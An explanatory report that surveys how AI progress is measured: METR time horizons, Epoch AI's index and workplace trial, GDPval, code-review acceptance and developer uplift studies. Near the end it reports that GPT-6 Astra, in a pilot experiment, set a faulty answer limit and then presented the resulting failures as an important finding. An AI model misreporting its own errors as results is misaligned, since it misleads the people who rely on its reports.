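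By then the suite had few tasks left that models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon lies somewhere beyond them and has to be extrapolated from the curve, which is why the intervals in the table are so wide. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

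### The November 2026 update

METR published its new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focused on abilities that could speed up AI research. They added tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

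If a work week is 40 hours, the longest horizon has reached the top of Cotra's range, though on a different set of tasks. Going from one hour to 40 takes just over five doublings, or about 19 months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. Kwa and colleagues had projected from their trend that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach it by about mid-2027.

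The change in the estimated doubling time from seven months to under four came mostly from looking at recent models separately and replacing some of the tasks. The January suite had already given a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the new rate of 3.6 months (about 110 days) does not show that progress sped up during 2026.

METR also included tasks without quick, clear feedback. Developers have improved models at programming and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Such training is easiest when a program can check the answer, and much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The long horizons might therefore reflect an ability limited to tasks with easily checked answers.

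In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored them. Press accounts differ on whether any of the designs was useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, says METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the results, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

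These results are good evidence of a gap, but they come from only two tasks. The judges of the first task design AI evaluations for a living, so a design could fail to impress them and still match the work of an average researcher. However, METR had seen a similar weakness in June. On an open-ended research task, Claude Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This makes it less likely that the November results are due to a bad choice of tasks. The November results also show that a model with a time horizon of a work week cannot do all the work a researcher does in a week.

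### Whose working time

METR's contractors are skilled but new to each project. An employee who maintains a program remembers its past bugs and knows what the organisation cares about, and the instructions include neither. METR accepts this objection and recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. It thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take.

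On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted their time horizons when METR measured task length by contractors' time, but not by maintainers' time. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 40-hour task would take a maintainer about two to eight hours. A difference this large matters more than most of the statistical objections. The horizon compares AI with skilled professionals who are new to a project, but many employers want to know how AI compares with staff who have worked there for years.

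### Uncertain lengths and the shape of the curve

Errors in task lengths make success look less closely related to length, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, so the 80% horizon comes out too short. For the best models, which succeed on most of the suite, the curve reaches 50% further beyond the longest tasks, so the 50% horizon comes out too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%.

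Another correction would raise the horizons instead of lowering them. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that counting these failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. It is therefore unclear whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two workers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

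The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis, because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. The main exception would be an error that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, those tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

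Some doublings of task length may also be harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Difficulty barely changed between two and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

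About three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the flat stretch, so progress in those two years was less impressive than the chart suggests. The flat stretch doesn't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes. METR defends its exponential trend line by arguing that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that the data show no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped trend would need.

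### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their performance improved at a similar rate on both the messier and tidier halves of the suite, with no sign of a plateau on either. METR later found that agents also scored much lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

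In July 2025 METR estimated horizons from nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The horizons generally grew at rates close to the seven-month doubling in software, but their lengths differed widely. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the same model might manage days of work in one field and only minutes in another.

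If time horizons grow at the same rate in every field, AI will eventually match its current best horizons in the fields where it is behind. A field with a horizon 30 times shorter than that of the leading field is about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the latest rate. However, METR's evidence for equal rates dates from 2025, and a program could score even the tasks that METR called messy.

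The writer Ramez Naam disputes that real work is keeping up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The extrapolated horizons are not METR's measurements, and four months is a short period to judge a trend. But a widening gap would be a more serious problem for the time horizon than a large constant one, because waiting would not close it.

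## Tests on real work: which measure predicts the result

A measure of AI progress could predict three things about work outside the test: which of two models will do better, how often a model's work will meet a human standard, and when models will meet that standard reliably. An index could rank every model correctly without helping an employer decide whether to accept the best model's work.

### Ranking the models

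Epoch AI has made the most direct comparison between its index and real work, using tasks its staff do regularly. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

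Epoch AI graded the results against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the rubric items (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra was then joint first with 169 and Fable 5.1 had 166. That three-point gap did not show up in the work, but it is within the index's usual margin of error. Open-weight models, which also trail the best closed models on benchmarks, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The benchmark ranking roughly matched the ranking on real work, though a trial with six models can't show much more than that.

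GDPx, a newer benchmark of professional tasks, gives some support to narrower indices. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote its 206 tasks with 14 specialist data companies, covering 11 fields that include chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the same weakness in the software scores that Lee reported. Someone choosing a model to write software would have learned more from the software scores than from the general score.

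The other two measures are less useful for choosing between models. The OECD rates the best that any AI system can do, so its levels don't distinguish one model from another. METR's time horizons do, but the confidence intervals for the best models are so wide that they overlap.

### Meeting a human standard

Hong and colleagues write that every task would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it. Hong reports that the six models in the November trial, including the two highest on the ECI, also fell short of the employee standard.

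A score of 65% can overstate how close models are to doing the job, because they may have earned their points on the easier items. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Even if all items were equally hard, the acceptance rate would be far below the score. Suppose a model meets each of a task's 20 items independently with the same probability. At 65% per item, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% it would meet them all 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82% of the time. Real items are not independent, but the example shows how scores can rise for years with little effect on how much work an employer hands over, and then suddenly have a large effect.

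Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Because the trial leaves out work that models already do well, it can't show what share of Epoch AI's work they can do.

### Code that passes the tests

A March study, METR (2026), examined the same problem in programming, where the test and the human judgment apply to the same piece of work. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The changes solved SWE-bench Verified problems from three open-source projects and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

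Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50% of the human baseline.

After this adjustment, the automatic tests still gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug.

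The size of this gap is fairly well established, since it appeared in all three projects. METR's evidence that the gap was widening is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests, which could make the gap look too large. In a small check, it found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, but it covered only problems that a model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. METR's study also covers no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point figure applies to 2025.

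### Judging finished work

Two other tests use human judgment instead of automatic scoring. For GDPval, OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations set tasks from their own work. Other professionals then graded a model's result against a human one without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, the graders judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's on just under half of the tasks.

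The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the following month, uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields to measure whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent scored 2.5% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or in an unusable form.

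These results are more than a year old and don't describe current models, but comparing them is still useful. Models of about the same date scored nearly 50% on GDPval and under 3% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the Remote Labor Index requires a complete product that someone would pay for. Whether AI was close to human level in late 2025 therefore depended largely on how much of the job a test included.

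Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks are not valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. Their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking where the best models will earn money, but it makes the benchmark a worse guide to how much of all work AI can do.

Experts also judge the results in these tests, but their question is much easier than the one the OECD's panels faced. They grade a finished document or design, so they don't have to imagine the system that would produce it, the task that divided the numeracy panel. Graders still disagree, as METR's 68% shows, but researchers can measure that disagreement and adjust for it.

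### People working with AI

Most workers use AI as a tool, so its effect on their output is another test of the measures. The best-known early result comes from a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, which let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so someone relying on that score would probably have expected the developers to get faster. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

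That result is now out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) said in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw estimates. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

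In November 2026 METR ran a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Researchers spent eight hours trying to make a training script run faster, some with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a model that scores better on benchmarks also helps people more. But METR used only one task, and its result, the script's running time, is one that a program can check. The design also can't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

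In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The two gains can differ widely if AI makes it easy to do things that hardly needed doing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, describes colleagues who generate web interfaces and diagrams that they would never have written by hand.

### Research at Anthropic

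Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa tried to work out what this meant for their research. The simplest version of the calculation is:

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output has grown, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the factor by which a researcher's total output grows as a result. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding.

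The estimate hardly changes if other work can replace coding more or less easily than the formula assumes. It depends much more on the quality of the code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is equally wordy, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, though others at METR disagreed.

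METR later examined Anthropic with far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports the main public finding, which is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR thinks AI's own contribution is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

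Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, estimates that researchers must be getting about ten times as much done to produce this effect. Labour is only one input, since researchers also need computing power to test ideas and train models. Doubling the overall pace would take a four- to ninefold increase in labour at first, and more as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

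Kwa's July estimate of 2.5 and Cotra's November estimate of ten are far apart, given that both are about the same company. Models improved in between, but the methods also differ, since Kwa started with lines of code and Cotra with the overall pace of progress.

The overall pace is a weak test of the index because METR measured it with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. If points on that scale don't correspond to equal amounts of useful ability, the doubling doesn't accurately measure gains in useful ability either. The redacted evidence may settle this, but outsiders can't check it.

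A large speed-up also doesn't mean that AI can replace researchers. METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but probably could not fully automate AI research. An assistant that does all the programming can save a researcher most of the week and still depend on the researcher to decide what to build.

### Whether the measures agree

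If the ECI and METR's time horizon measured the same ability, one should predict the other. In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict horizons from an extended version of the ECI, using a formula fitted to eight models that METR had already measured. The formula matched those eight horizons well, which is easy because it was fitted to them. It gave a very high estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's score on ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster did not trust this estimate and guessed about 8.7 hours instead.

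METR's corrected figure was about 12 hours, so the guess was a little over a quarter too low, or about two months of progress at the rate METR had estimated in January. This is a good result for a quick forecast, but METR's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and almost any sensible guess would have fallen within it. The method was also unstable. When Google published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro a few days later, the new data changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved ahead of Opus 4.6.

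Agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on software and reasoning tasks with clear answers. They could agree closely and both be wrong about work that neither covers.

Neither measure has a good record yet of predicting when models will reach a human standard at work. Naam's comparison with staff data from OpenAI and Google is weak evidence against using horizons to predict dates. Epoch AI's trial could eventually provide a better test if Epoch repeats it with the same tasks.

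No one seems to have published a test of whether the OECD's levels, or its gap index, predict how much workers use AI or what happens to their jobs. For the gap index to be predictive, AI use would have to grow faster, or hiring fall more, in occupations with small gaps than in otherwise similar ones with large gaps. Until someone tests this, the index is a plausible description of which jobs AI could affect, but its predictive accuracy is unknown.

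### Missing ability or missing context

Models do worse at work than on tests, perhaps because the tests overstate their ability or because real work requires context, feedback and checking that nobody gave the models. An employer can supply missing context today, but has to wait for a better model if the ability is missing.

METR's code study mostly supports the second explanation. A model that ignores a project's conventions may not know them. Human contributors usually learn them when a maintainer sends back their first attempt, but the models got only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems, and it does not claim that models are incapable of passing review. A lack of context also hinders people, as METR found when its contractors worked slowly on its own software.

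Missing context explains much less of Epoch AI's results. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the company's graphic style but still crammed too much information into its chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, even though its own results contained enough information to reveal the mistake. METR found similar weaknesses when it asked models to design evaluations and to choose research priorities.

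Missing context probably matters most in well-defined work such as fixing a known bug, while in open-ended work the models probably do lack judgment. The evidence for the second claim is limited because Epoch AI's rubric describes what the company expects of employees, not how they perform when measured. A new employee's first draft might also miss some of the items. It would be fairer to score new employees' first drafts on the same rubric, then give both the employees and the models the same comments and let them try again.
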